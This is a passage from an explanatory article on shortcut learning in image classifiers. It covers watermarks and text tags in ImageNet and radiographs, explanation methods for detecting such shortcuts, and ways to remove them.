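| Unknown tag: spurious and normal models on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: spurious and normal models on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm: normal model on tagged images, and the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

When an image contained the tag and the model relied on it, the heatmaps mostly marked the tag (first row). But they also tended to mark it when the model did not rely on it (last row). With the dog photographs, the gradient heatmaps of normal models were even slightly closer to the ideal (0.76) than those of spurious models (0.71).

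The row for an unknown tag is harder to interpret. It covers the case where someone has only untagged images. A high value means that the two models' heatmaps look alike, so nothing would arouse suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal the tag in this case. By their own rule of thumb, however, three of the four values indicate weak similarity, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. Two normal models might differ just as much, and in any case a difference on an untagged hand does not point to a tag.

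The concept tests gave a clearer result. When the researchers tested the tag as a concept, TCAV distinguished the spurious model from the normal one without raising false alarms. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for the two models were too similar to tell apart, so TCAV could detect the tag only if someone thought to test for it.

They also tried ranking the training images by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged image, more of the top-ranked training images had tags if the model was spurious. The user would again have to start with a tagged image and then notice what the top-ranked images had in common.

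### A study with 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge models that classified dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told some participants about possible artefacts and left the others uninformed. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the model's predictions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

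| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who knew about the possible artefacts and saw TCAV results rejected the spurious model. Uninformed people who saw explanations rated it 3, one point lower than those who saw none, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so they were undecided. Heatmaps did not lead people to reject the model even when they knew what to look for. TCAV may have worked better because it gives a number for a named concept, while people viewing a heatmap have to decide whether a bright patch matters.

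### Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, partly disagree with this conclusion. They argue that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than people can see in them, and that the similarity measures used by Adebayo and colleagues miss this information. In a toy test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known artefacts, while perfect heatmaps scored 1. This shows that such scores need a baseline, although the measure may not fail in the same way on the radiographs, since Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between two images of random noise.

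Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a second classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model it explains uses a shortcut. The second classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For each artefact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each.

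The images showed simple shapes, and the artefacts were a small square, a stripe and random noise. Heatmap scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 for flat shapes and from 0.99 to 1.00 for three-dimensional shapes. For three-dimensional shapes, the scores were almost as high for images without the artefact from unrelated classes. A person looking at those heatmaps would have seen no obvious sign of a shortcut.

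These results suggest that a shortcut affects a model's heatmaps more widely than one would expect. However, the artefact was unknown only in a limited sense, because the second classifier was tested on new models but had learned from 70 others with exactly the same shortcut. Anyone who can train 70 models to rely on a particular tag already knows about the tag, and could test a new model for the shortcut much more easily by adding the tag to some images. The paper does not show that a classifier trained on one artefact can detect another, and none of its artefacts was text.

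### A watermark on cats and dogs

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) study the false alarms. They used 4,800 photographs of cats, 4,800 of dogs, and a pale, translucent watermark with a logo and a laboratory's name. The logo and letters covered about 12% of the image.

The researchers trained 25 networks on each of three versions of the collection, using different random splits of the photographs and different starting weights. In the confounded version, the watermark was on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it was evidence for "dog". In the balanced version, it was on half of each, so it did not help distinguish dogs from cats. The third version had no watermarks.

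They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog photograph a higher dog score than a random cat photograph. A coin toss would score 0.5. A rule that used only the watermark would score 0.80 on the confounded photographs and 0.5 on the others. The networks' average scores were:

| Training photographs | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on unmarked |
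|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Unmarked | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded photographs had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. They scored best, at 0.92, on photographs like their training data, and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. They still recognised many of the animals, so they relied only partly on the watermark.

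The networks did better with no watermarks than with balanced ones because AUROC depends only on how the photographs rank by dog score. In the balanced photographs, the watermark raises the dog scores of marked cats, and some of them overtake unmarked dogs. Without watermarks, no photograph gets this boost, so the ranking changes less. If the networks used a fixed cut-off to separate dogs from cats, they might label many unmarked dogs as cats, and the AUROC of 0.86 would not reveal it.

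### Heatmaps highlighted the watermark either way

If heatmaps show what a network has learned, they should highlight the watermark much more for networks trained on the confounded photographs than for those trained on the balanced ones. Clark and colleagues tested this with five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP is the method that revealed the horse tag.

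They made a marked and an unmarked copy of every test photograph. For each heatmap, they divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark area by the average for the whole image. A ratio of 1 means these pixels were no more important than the rest. The ratio was typically around 1 for unmarked copies and around 2 for marked ones, regardless of which photographs the network was trained on. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no information from any network, gave similar results.

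The researchers calculated R², the share of the variation in these values that a factor accounts for. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph accounted for 45% to 67%, depending on the method, while whether the network had learned from confounded or balanced photographs accounted for only 2% to 3%. The heatmaps were therefore of little use for telling whether a network treated the watermark as evidence.

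The 3% figure applies only to that comparison. When the networks trained on unmarked photographs were included, training accounted for 8% to 31% of the variation, because the watermark stood out most for those networks. This does not help find shortcuts, since those networks could not have learned to use the watermark as one.

Clark and colleagues conclude that heatmaps mainly respond to salience, meaning how much something stands out in the image. They then reversed their brightness coding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones. The photographs looked the same and the networks performed as well as before. But one version of LRP and one other method now gave the pale watermark less importance than the same area in unmarked copies. The LRP formula helps explain this, because it gives no relevance to a pixel with a value of 0, even if the network depends on that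 spot being dark.

A network may also have to use a watermark's pixels to cancel out its effect. Suppose a patch of fur has a value of 3 and a watermark over it adds 2, making 5. The network measures the watermark nearby, where its value is 2, and subtracts that from 5 to get 3. The result is 3 with or without the watermark, so a removal test would correctly find no effect. But LRP assigns the two inputs relevances of 5 and −2, which makes the watermark seem to matter.

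### How far the watermark result reaches

Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every heatmap score, which turns −2 into 2, and did not look separately at evidence for "dog" and for "cat". This discards information that could help reveal a shortcut. The watermark should consistently support "dog" in a network trained on the confounded photographs, whereas its contributions might cancel out in one trained on the balanced photographs, as in the example above. Heatmaps that keep the signs, and are made for the class associated with the text, might therefore separate the two kinds of network better. Adebayo and colleagues recommend choosing that class, although their own heatmaps still gave false alarms.

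The 3% figure also slightly understates the effect of training, because it is a share of all the variation, most of which comes from comparing marked and unmarked copies. For the version of LRP with ε, the presence of the watermark accounted for 70% of the variation in this comparison, so training accounted for about a tenth of the remaining 30%. With every method, the watermark received slightly more importance when it had been informative in training, as it should, but the difference would be hard to see in a single heatmap.

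The networks trained on unmarked photographs scored 0.90 on such photographs but only 0.85 on the confounded ones, so the unfamiliar watermark did disturb their predictions. A heatmap that highlighted the watermark may therefore have been right about what affected the prediction, but it would be a mistake to infer that the network had learned to associate the watermark with dogs.

The experiment used one fairly small type of network, default settings for the heatmaps and a large, bright watermark. The researchers did not measure how much importance the heatmaps gave the animals, so they can't rule out that the animals received as much as the watermark or more. Moving the watermark around the image gave similar results, and so did an experiment that changed the brightness of whole photographs. The finding about the horse tag still holds, because edited photographs confirmed it.

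### Suspected and unsuspected text

Someone who suspects a particular tag can test it as a concept, preferably in several layers and with examples from more than one class. A positive result is good evidence that the network represents the tag and that the tag pushes it towards the class. A heatmap of a tagged image is weaker evidence, since bright lettering may light up anyway. An insertion test is usually simpler than either, and the concept test or heatmap can then help show where in the network or image the effect arises.

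A concept test will miss a text shortcut unless "text" is on the list of concepts to try. Heatmaps can suggest a shortcut nobody suspected, as they did with the horses, but mainly on images that contain the text. If a tag is on a fifth of a class's images, ten images chosen at random have an 89% chance of including at least one tagged image. If it is on one image in a hundred, the chance is only about 10%. Even then, the viewer has to notice the highlighted tag and think it worth testing, so a set of heatmaps with nothing suspicious is weak evidence that a model has no shortcut.

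## The Chinese watermark on cardboard boxes in ImageNet

ImageNet's 1,000 classes of web photographs include "carton", a cardboard box. Many of the training photographs of cartons have a line of pale Chinese characters across the middle, and networks trained on ImageNet have learned to treat such characters as a sign of a carton. Developers often adapt these networks to other tasks, so the shortcut can matter there too.

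Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) write in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that the characters name a carton factory or a contact person there. They suspect that the association in ImageNet comes from the web. Presumably, factories that advertise boxes online stamp their names on the pictures.

Researchers compare classifiers on ImageNet's validation set, a held-out set of photographs in which no carton has the watermark. A classifier that relies on the watermark should therefore score lower on cartons, unlike the classifier whose test score for horses rose because it relied on the copyright tag.

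### A low score on cartons

Li and colleagues report that ResNet-50, a widely used network, correctly labelled 48% of the validation photographs of cartons, compared with 76% of the photographs in all 1,000 classes. This gap is a reason to suspect that ResNet-50 relies on the watermark, since a network that did so would do badly on cartons without it.

But cartons may simply be hard to recognise. A plain box has few distinctive features, and some of the network's wrong answers, such as "printer", "modem" and "paper towel", are things that come in boxes. The training and validation photographs may also differ in other ways. The published results for cartons change in steps of 2 percentage points, which suggests 50 validation photographs. If a tenth of all carton photographs had the watermark, a random sample of 50 would have only about a 0.5% chance of containing none. The two sets therefore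 probably came from somewhat different mixtures of sources, and the validation photographs may have lacked other features the network relied on besides the watermark.

Heatmaps are also inconclusive because the carton watermark lies across the box, whereas the horse tag was in a corner, well away from the horse. A bright patch in the middle of a heatmap could mean that the network is using the characters, the cardboard or both. Li and colleagues think this ambiguity may be why earlier researchers overlooked the shortcut.

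### Searching 1,000 classes with SpRAy

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, by another group, describes the carton watermark in a version from December 2020, two years before Li and colleagues presented it as their own discovery. The paper was first released in 2019 and published in a journal in 2022.

The researchers found the watermark by extending SpRAy, the method for sorting a class's heatmaps into groups. To avoid inspecting the eigenvalues of 1,000 classes by hand, they scored each class by how clearly its heatmaps split into groups and looked at the highest-scoring classes first.

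The score comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the distance between groups with the spread inside them. If each heatmap were a single number x, the comparison would be:

separability = Σₖ (μₖ − μ)² / Σₖ Σᵢ (xᵢ − μₖ)²

Here μₖ is the average of group k, μ is the overall average, and the inner sum covers the heatmaps in group k. Suppose one group has the values 1, 2 and 3 and the other has 11, 12 and 13. The group averages are 2 and 12 and the overall average is 7, so the numerator is 25 + 25 = 50. The denominator is 4, so the separability is 12.5. For groups with the values 1, 5, 9 and 5, 9, 13, the separability is 8/64 = 0.125. The real method uses many dimensions, normalises the result, and averages it over several ways of dividing the heatmaps into groups.

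The researchers applied this to VGG-16, an older network trained on ImageNet. To check the scores, they looked for likely shortcuts in the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring ones and 63 chosen at random. Within the top 20, a higher score was a good sign of a likely shortcut. In the other two groups, the score was no better than chance, and some of those classes also had likely shortcuts, so a low score doesn't mean a class is free of them.

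A high score does not always indicate a shortcut. The two most distinct groups for "swimming trunks" were ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. The third showed men's bare upper bodies, which do suggest a shortcut.

SpRAy found two watermarks on pictures of cartons, the line of Chinese characters and a mark in Latin letters at the bottom right. The second came from the online marketplace Alibaba and also appeared in many other classes. SpRAy also found a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, and a grey border with a watermark on pictures of mountain bikes.

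A simpler approach would be to look for training pictures that are unusual for their class. The researchers tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They put a grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures, trained a network, and searched for pictures with unusual activations. The search found the patched pictures no better than chance. It worked perfectly when they put the patch on pictures of other things and labelled those "aeroplane". A truck labelled "aeroplane" is unusual for its class, but an aeroplane with a patch still looks like an aeroplane, just as a carton with a watermark still looks like a carton.

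### Two ways to remove the artefact from a model

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* also proposes two ways to stop a trained network from using a text artefact. Deleting every watermarked photograph and retraining would be simpler, but it would throw away useful pictures of boxes, and retraining a large network can be expensive.

The first method, Augmentative Class Artifact Compensation (A-ClArC), adds the artefact to pictures of other classes and trains the network further. Once goldfish and garbage trucks carry the watermark as well, it no longer helps to identify cartons, and training should reduce the network's reliance on it. The researchers copied the watermark from a carton photograph by hand and blended it into other pictures:

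new pixel = (1 − α) × old pixel + α × watermark pixel

The opacity α is 0 wherever there is no watermark. If black is 0 and white is 1, a white character with an opacity of 0.5 changes a dark pixel from 0.2 to 0.6.

They trained the network further on 100 of the ImageNet classes. For comparison, they gave a second copy of the network the same amount of extra training on unaltered pictures. They then tested both copies on the ordinary validation photographs and versions that all had the Chinese watermark. The A-ClArC network was clearly more accurate than the comparison network on the watermarked versions and about as accurate on the ordinary photographs.

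The other watermarks had much less effect to begin with. Adding the Alibaba watermark lowered the accuracy of both copies only slightly, and A-ClArC brought no visible improvement. The researchers suggest that cropping often removed this small corner mark during training, and it was not specific to cartons. Adding the garbage truck watermark to every picture also had little effect, although the heatmaps had highlighted it. This fits the later finding by Clark and colleagues that heatmaps highlight watermarks whether or not a network has learned to use them in classification.

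The second method, Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), needs no further training of the network. It finds the direction in a layer's activations that separates pictures with the artefact from pictures without it, much as the concept activation vectors described above do. It then moves every picture to the same position along that direction:

h(x) = x − (v · x)v + (v · z)v

Here x is the list of activations for a picture, v is the artefact direction, with length 1, and z is the average of x over clean pictures, those without the artefact. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and clean pictures average 1 along v. A watermarked picture with activations (4, 4.5) has a value of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 6 along v. Subtracting 5v gives (1, 0.5), which lowers the value along v to the clean average of 1.

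This correction works well only if every other feature the network uses is at right angles to v. If v points partly towards "box", as the vector for "red" pointed partly towards "triangle" in the experiment by Nicolson and colleagues, the correction will also remove some of the evidence for cartons.

### ImageNet-W

Li and colleagues tested the watermark on many more networks. They created ImageNet-W, a copy of the ImageNet validation set with a watermark on every photograph. The watermark repeats 捷径, the Chinese word for "shortcut", three times in white characters at about half opacity. On a standard 224-by-224-pixel picture, the font size is 36, so the six characters span nearly the whole width.

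They measured the effect in two ways:

IN-W Gap = accuracy on ImageNet-W − accuracy on the original photographs

Carton Gap = accuracy on cartons in ImageNet-W − accuracy on the original photographs of cartons

The IN-W Gap covers all 1,000 classes, so it is almost entirely an insertion test. The gap would be 0 for a network that ignores the watermark and negative for a network misled by it. The Carton Gap is positive if the watermark helps the network to recognise cartons.

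ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, an IN-W Gap of −26.7 points, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, from 48% to 88%. This is the best evidence that the network uses the watermark as a sign of a carton. If the characters only covered part of the picture or disrupted recognition in general, accuracy on cartons should have fallen too.

Even so, the test does not show how well ResNet-50 would have recognised plain cartons if none of its training photographs had been watermarked. Part of the original gap between 48% and 76% may exist because cartons are difficult to recognise.

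The table gives results for some of the networks. The last column shows how much the watermark raised the probability that a network assigned to "carton", averaged over all the photographs.

| Network | Original accuracy | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap | Rise in probability of "carton" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 | 7.56 |
| RegNet, a larger network of a similar kind | 80.8% | −14.1 | +32 | 3.74 |
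| ViT-L/16, a transformer | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 | 0.82 |
| MAE ViT-H/14, a larger transformer | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 | 0.43 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, from OpenAI | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 | 0.01 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, trained on LAION-2B | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 | 0.03 |
| Average of all networks in the main comparison | 78.6% | −10.7 | +26.7 | 1.74 |

The first four networks learned the 1,000 classes from ImageNet alone. The average Carton Gap happens to be the same size as ResNet-50's IN-W Gap, but the two gaps measure different things.

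The larger transformers lost much less accuracy overall than ResNet-50 because they were better at recognising other things through the watermark. But their accuracy on cartons still rose by 30 points or more, so they still relied on the watermark a good deal there. A developer who looked only at the IN-W Gap might wrongly conclude that these models had almost stopped using the shortcut.

The IN-W Gap also includes errors unrelated to cartons. The CLIP networks, which Li and colleagues used for zero-shot classification, lost 3.6 to 4.9 points of accuracy, but their average probability of "carton" rose by only 0.01 to 0.03 points, so nearly all of their new errors must have been other classes. Large characters across the middle of a picture can hide details or suggest other classes.

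### How strong is the result for CLIP?

The Carton Gap for the zero-shot CLIP networks was 12 to 16 points. Li and colleagues point out that LAION, a collection of web images used to train some of these networks, also contains watermarked cartons, which could explain the gap.

But the evidence is weaker for CLIP than for ResNet-50. A gap of 12 points is only six of the 50 carton photographs. Li and colleagues also put the watermark on photographs from ImageNetV2, a newer test set with the same classes. There, the Carton Gap was 70 points for ResNet-50 but 0 for OpenAI's CLIP network and for one trained on a smaller version of LAION. Two networks trained on the larger version had gaps of 20 and 30 points. But ImageNetV2 has only ten carton photographs, so each one accounts for 10 points, and a gap of 0 could easily hide a small effect.

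All the networks in the comparison date from early 2023 or before, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

### Other characters and scripts

The watermark in ImageNet-W does not name a factory, and it still makes networks answer "carton". Li and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 with other text:

| Text | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.64 | +40 |
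| Korean, "shortcut" twice | −12.30 | +34 |
| Chinese, the numbers one to six | −6.12 | +22 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | −2.66 | +18 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.39 | +8 |
| The letters a to l | −5.54 | +4 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | −7.79 | +4 |

Every text lowered overall accuracy and raised accuracy on cartons. Li and colleagues conclude that the shortcut depends on the presence of a watermark, not on its content. They are right if "content" refers to the meaning of the words, but the word "shortcut" had a much larger effect in Chinese than in English or Arabic.

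The effect also depends on what the writing looks like. The Carton Gap was ten times as large for the first Chinese text as for the letters a to l, whose gap of 4 points represents only two photographs. The Chinese numbers, which have simple shapes (一二三 have one, two and three strokes), had about half as much effect on cartons as the more complex characters. Li and colleagues suggest that the effect is strongest when the text looks most like the watermarks in the training photographs. ResNet-50 has probably learned the look of a row of dense characters without learning any particular word.

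ImageNet-W uses the first text partly because it had the largest effect of the texts tested, so the drop of 26.7 points is close to the worst case among them. An ordinary watermark in another script would cause a smaller drop.

### Monitors, brooms, aprons and safes

The experiment in which Bykov and colleagues stamped random characters on photographs also shows that Chinese characters affect the scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", as well as "carton".

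Bykov and colleagues measured each class's response by AUROC, here the probability A that a random stamped photograph gets a higher score than a random clean one. They took the larger of A and 1 − A as the class's sensitivity, so a class that reliably scores lower when there are Chinese characters also counts as sensitive. They found classes that responded in each direction. In GoogLeNet, one of the 20 networks, 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to Chinese characters.

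If the watermark raises the scores for monitors and safes as well as cartons, a model could assign a watermarked picture of a bird to any of these classes. This may help explain the fall in accuracy on ImageNet-W.

A high sensitivity does not mean that the characters often change the answer. Suppose the characters raised the score for "broom" by 0.01 on every picture, and the scores for "broom" on the clean pictures were all nearly equal. A would be 1, but the characters would hardly ever make the network answer "broom". The experiment also does not show why these classes respond. Their training photographs may contain similar watermarks, or the network may have learned to detect the characters from cartons and used the same units for other classes.

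Bykov and colleagues also adapted DenseNet-161 to a new task by training only its last layer on Caltech-256, a different collection of photographs. Some of the new classes also responded to Chinese characters, because the last layer used features learned from ImageNet. Leaving out the 0.5% of features most sensitive to the characters greatly reduced this response, and leaving out as many as 10% had no significant effect on accuracy. This is an easy precaution for anyone reusing such a network, provided they know which kind of text to test for.

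### A search with neural PCA

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes in *Spurious Features Everywhere* without deciding in advance what to look for. Their method, neural principal component analysis (neural PCA), identifies the main ways in which the network's internal representations of photographs in the same class differ.

For each training photograph of a class, neural PCA computes how much each feature contributes to the class score in the network's last layer. It then finds the directions in which these contributions vary most across the photographs. If only some photographs of hummingbirds include a bird feeder, one direction may correspond to the feeder.

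Let ψ be the list of contributions for one photograph, ψ̄ the average list for the class, and v a direction of length 1. The amount that v adds to the class score, compared with the average photograph, is:

α = (sum of the entries of v) × (v · (ψ − ψ̄))

In an invented example with two features, the average contributions are (4, 3) and one photograph has (7, 7), a difference of (3, 4). If v = (0.6, 0.8), its entries add up to 1.4, and v · (3, 4) = 5, so α = 1.4 × 5 = 7. The average photograph scores 4 + 3 = 7 and this one scores 14, so the direction v accounts for the whole difference in score. In general, the values of α for all the directions add up to exactly the difference in score.

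To see what a direction represents, the researchers started with a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels to increase α. If a bird feeder appeared but no bird, a feeder alone probably made the network more likely to predict a hummingbird. The method only works with a network trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input. With other networks, adjusting the pixels would produce noise.

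For each class, the researchers generated such images for 128 directions and kept the ten that the network assigned to the class most confidently. A person then looked at each image alongside the five training photographs with the highest α and their heatmaps. A direction counted as a shortcut if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the photographs consistently contained the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted it. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 features in 230 classes remained.

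Neuhaus and colleagues then collected real photographs that contained a suspicious feature but not the class object. For several features, they found photographs that four networks all assigned to the wrong class, such as bird feeders without birds that were labelled "hummingbird". This has the same purpose as an insertion test, but the photographs are unedited, so an artificial-looking edit cannot have caused the result.

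They assembled such photographs for 100 of the features into a test set called Spurious ImageNet. Several of these features involve writing:

- plain text, for "safe", "bulletproof vest" and "sleeping bag"
- handwriting, for "quill" and "fountain pen"
- labels, for "hard disc", "Band Aid", "beer bottle" and "pop bottle"

Most of the other features are things like branches, snow, water or people. Carton is not among the 100 classes, but Bykov and colleagues found that "safe" is one of the classes that respond to Chinese characters, so two quite different methods connect "safe" with text.

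A network that relies on a beer label may be responding to its colours or shape instead of its words. This reliance becomes a problem when the label alone is enough for the network to classify an image as "beer bottle".

Spurious ImageNet includes only photographs that at least two of four networks had already misclassified, so it does not show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

Neuhaus and colleagues also propose a fix based on neural PCA, called SpuFix. It subtracts α from the class score whenever α is positive for a direction marked as a shortcut. In the example above, the photograph's score would fall from 14 to 7. They measured the effect by calculating the probability that a real picture of the class scores higher than a picture with only the misleading feature. For the network used in the search, this probability rose from 0.63 to 0.76 on average, while accuracy on ImageNet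 fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. For most other networks, the improvement was much smaller, often around 0.01, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Li and colleagues found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another, so they named their paper after the game Whac-A-Mole.

The clearest evidence comes from UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures that contain no text. The task is to tell city cars, such as saloons, from country vehicles, such as pickup trucks. In training, 95% of the vehicles have a matching background, such as an alley for a city car or a forest road for a country vehicle, and 95% have a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. A network trained in the ordinary way was correct 97.6% of the time on pictures in the same proportions. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points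 when only the background was mismatched, by 11.2 when only the object was, and by 69.2 when both were.

The researchers then used background labels to give more weight to the kinds of picture the network gets wrong. The loss from a mismatched background fell from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but the loss from a mismatched object rose from 11.3 to 26.9. With the background less useful, the network relied more on the object beside the car. These figures are averages over six training runs, and the increase is large, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

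For ImageNet, they studied three shortcuts: the watermark, surface texture and background. They measured the texture gap as the change in accuracy when pictures are repainted in other artistic styles, and the background gap as the change when a picture's background comes from a random class instead of its own. They also tried training on pictures altered to reduce reliance on each shortcut. In these tests, they retrained only the last layer of ResNet-50, so the starting figures differ slightly from those above.

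| Training of the last layer | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap | Texture gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
| With altered textures | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | −5.7 |
| With altered backgrounds | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | −4.7 |
| With random watermarks | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | −5.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −6.2 | +10 | −61.0 | −3.8 |

Changing the textures or backgrounds raised the Carton Gap from 30 to 36 points. The altered pictures suggest that the gap grew because the watermark remained a reliable sign of a carton while other cues became less reliable. Repainting a carton changes the look of the cardboard, but the characters keep their shapes and sometimes stand out more. Replacing the background leaves the watermark in place because it lies across the box.

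This explanation is plausible, but a rise of 6 points is only three photographs out of 50. The IN-W Gap barely changed, and it improved slightly with altered backgrounds. When Li and colleagues trained an entire ResNet-50 on repainted pictures, the Carton Gap rose from 40 to 52 points, but the IN-W Gap shrank from −26.6 to −17.3. Whether the watermark shortcut became stronger therefore depends on the measure. The UrbanCars results are much more convincing evidence of a trade-off than the watermark results.

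### The Last Layer Ensemble

Li and colleagues' own solution, the Last Layer Ensemble, trains several last layers on top of one shared network. Each layer learns from one kind of picture: ordinary, with altered textures, with altered backgrounds or with random watermarks. A separate classifier estimates which kind of picture the network has received, and the matching layer's prediction gets the most weight.

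In an invented example, the layer trained on ordinary pictures gives a watermarked picture of a goldfish a score of 8 for carton and 4 for goldfish. The layer trained on watermarked pictures gives it 1 for carton and 5 for goldfish. If the separate classifier weights the first layer 0.1 and the second 0.9, the carton score is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7 and the goldfish score is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.9, so the answer is "goldfish".

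For ResNet-50, the ensemble reduced all the gaps in the table, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 76.39% to 76.25%. The weights were essential, since simply averaging the layers gave an IN-W Gap of −17.8 and a Carton Gap of 36, worse than with ordinary training. For MAE ViT-H/14, the large transformer in the earlier table, the ensemble reduced the IN-W Gap from −3.5 to −1.1 but the Carton Gap only from 30 to 28 points.

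The random watermarks used in training were made of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, and the test watermark was Chinese. The test therefore shows that the ensemble handles new text in a familiar style, but not that it would handle a hospital tag or an English brand name. The method also requires someone to list the shortcuts first and find a way to alter each one, so it could not have protected a network from the carton watermark before anyone knew about it.

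## Letters and hospital tags on radiographs

Radiographs (X-ray images) usually carry a letter L or R that marks the patient's left or right side, so that nobody reads the image the wrong way round. The letter is often a metal token that a technician places beside the patient, and it appears as a white shape near a corner. It counts as scene text because the token was in front of the detector when the image was taken.

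Other writing is overlaid on the image, and radiologists call it "burned in". Kodali and Berleant (2023), in *Visual Question Answering (VQA) on Images with Superimposed Text*, mention patient identification codes, copyright notices and notes on what the image shows. Mammograms may have burned-in markers for the side and view, and ultrasound images may have the name of an organ or the size of a lump.

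Most of this writing is useful to doctors, so hospitals will keep adding it. An L or a hospital's name can predict illness in a dataset that combines images from hospitals with different markers and different shares of ill patients, even though it is not a sign of illness.

### How a tag comes to predict disease

In a hypothetical example, hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 chest radiographs, and each hospital uses its own style of tag. Pneumonia appears in 400 of A's radiographs and 100 of B's, so a radiograph with A's tag has a 40% chance of showing pneumonia, compared with 10% for one with B's tag.

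Medical studies usually shorten AUROC to AUC. Here it is the chance that a random radiograph with pneumonia outscores a random one without, with ties counting as half. Suppose a rule gives every radiograph from A a high score and every one from B a low score. Of the 500 radiographs with pneumonia, 80% come from A. Of the 1,500 without, 40% come from A and 60% from B. The AUC is:

0.8 × 0.6 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70

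In the pairs covered by the first term, the radiograph with pneumonia comes from A and the other comes from B, so the rule ranks them correctly. The second term covers pairs from the same hospital, which tie. The rule thus reaches 0.70 without using the lungs. On A alone or B alone, it would reach 0.5, because every radiograph would get the same score.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found the same pattern in real data. They collected 158,323 chest radiographs from three American sources:

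| Source | Radiographs | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

Some of this difference comes from the labels. Software labelled the Mount Sinai radiographs from the written reports and counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. Most of these radiographs also came from patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

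The researchers trained one network on NIH radiographs, one on Mount Sinai radiographs and one on both. They tested all three on patients kept out of training and on the Indiana radiographs, which none of the networks had trained on. The AUCs were:

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
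| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did worse at the other than at their own. They also did worse at Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 radiographs with pneumonia, so that difference could be due to chance.

The network trained on radiographs from both Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when the two hospitals' radiographs were tested separately. Much of the pooled score must therefore come from ranking Mount Sinai radiographs above NIH ones. A rule that ignored the images and used only each hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the pooled test.

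Zech and colleagues treat the fall from 0.931 on the internal test to 0.815 at Indiana as a failure to generalise. But 0.815 is higher than the same network's score at either training hospital and the other two networks' scores at Indiana. Pooling the hospitals may not have made the network any worse, but it certainly inflated the internal test score.

A second experiment gives better evidence that unequal hospitals can harm a network. Zech and colleagues drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% had pneumonia overall. They changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

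| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
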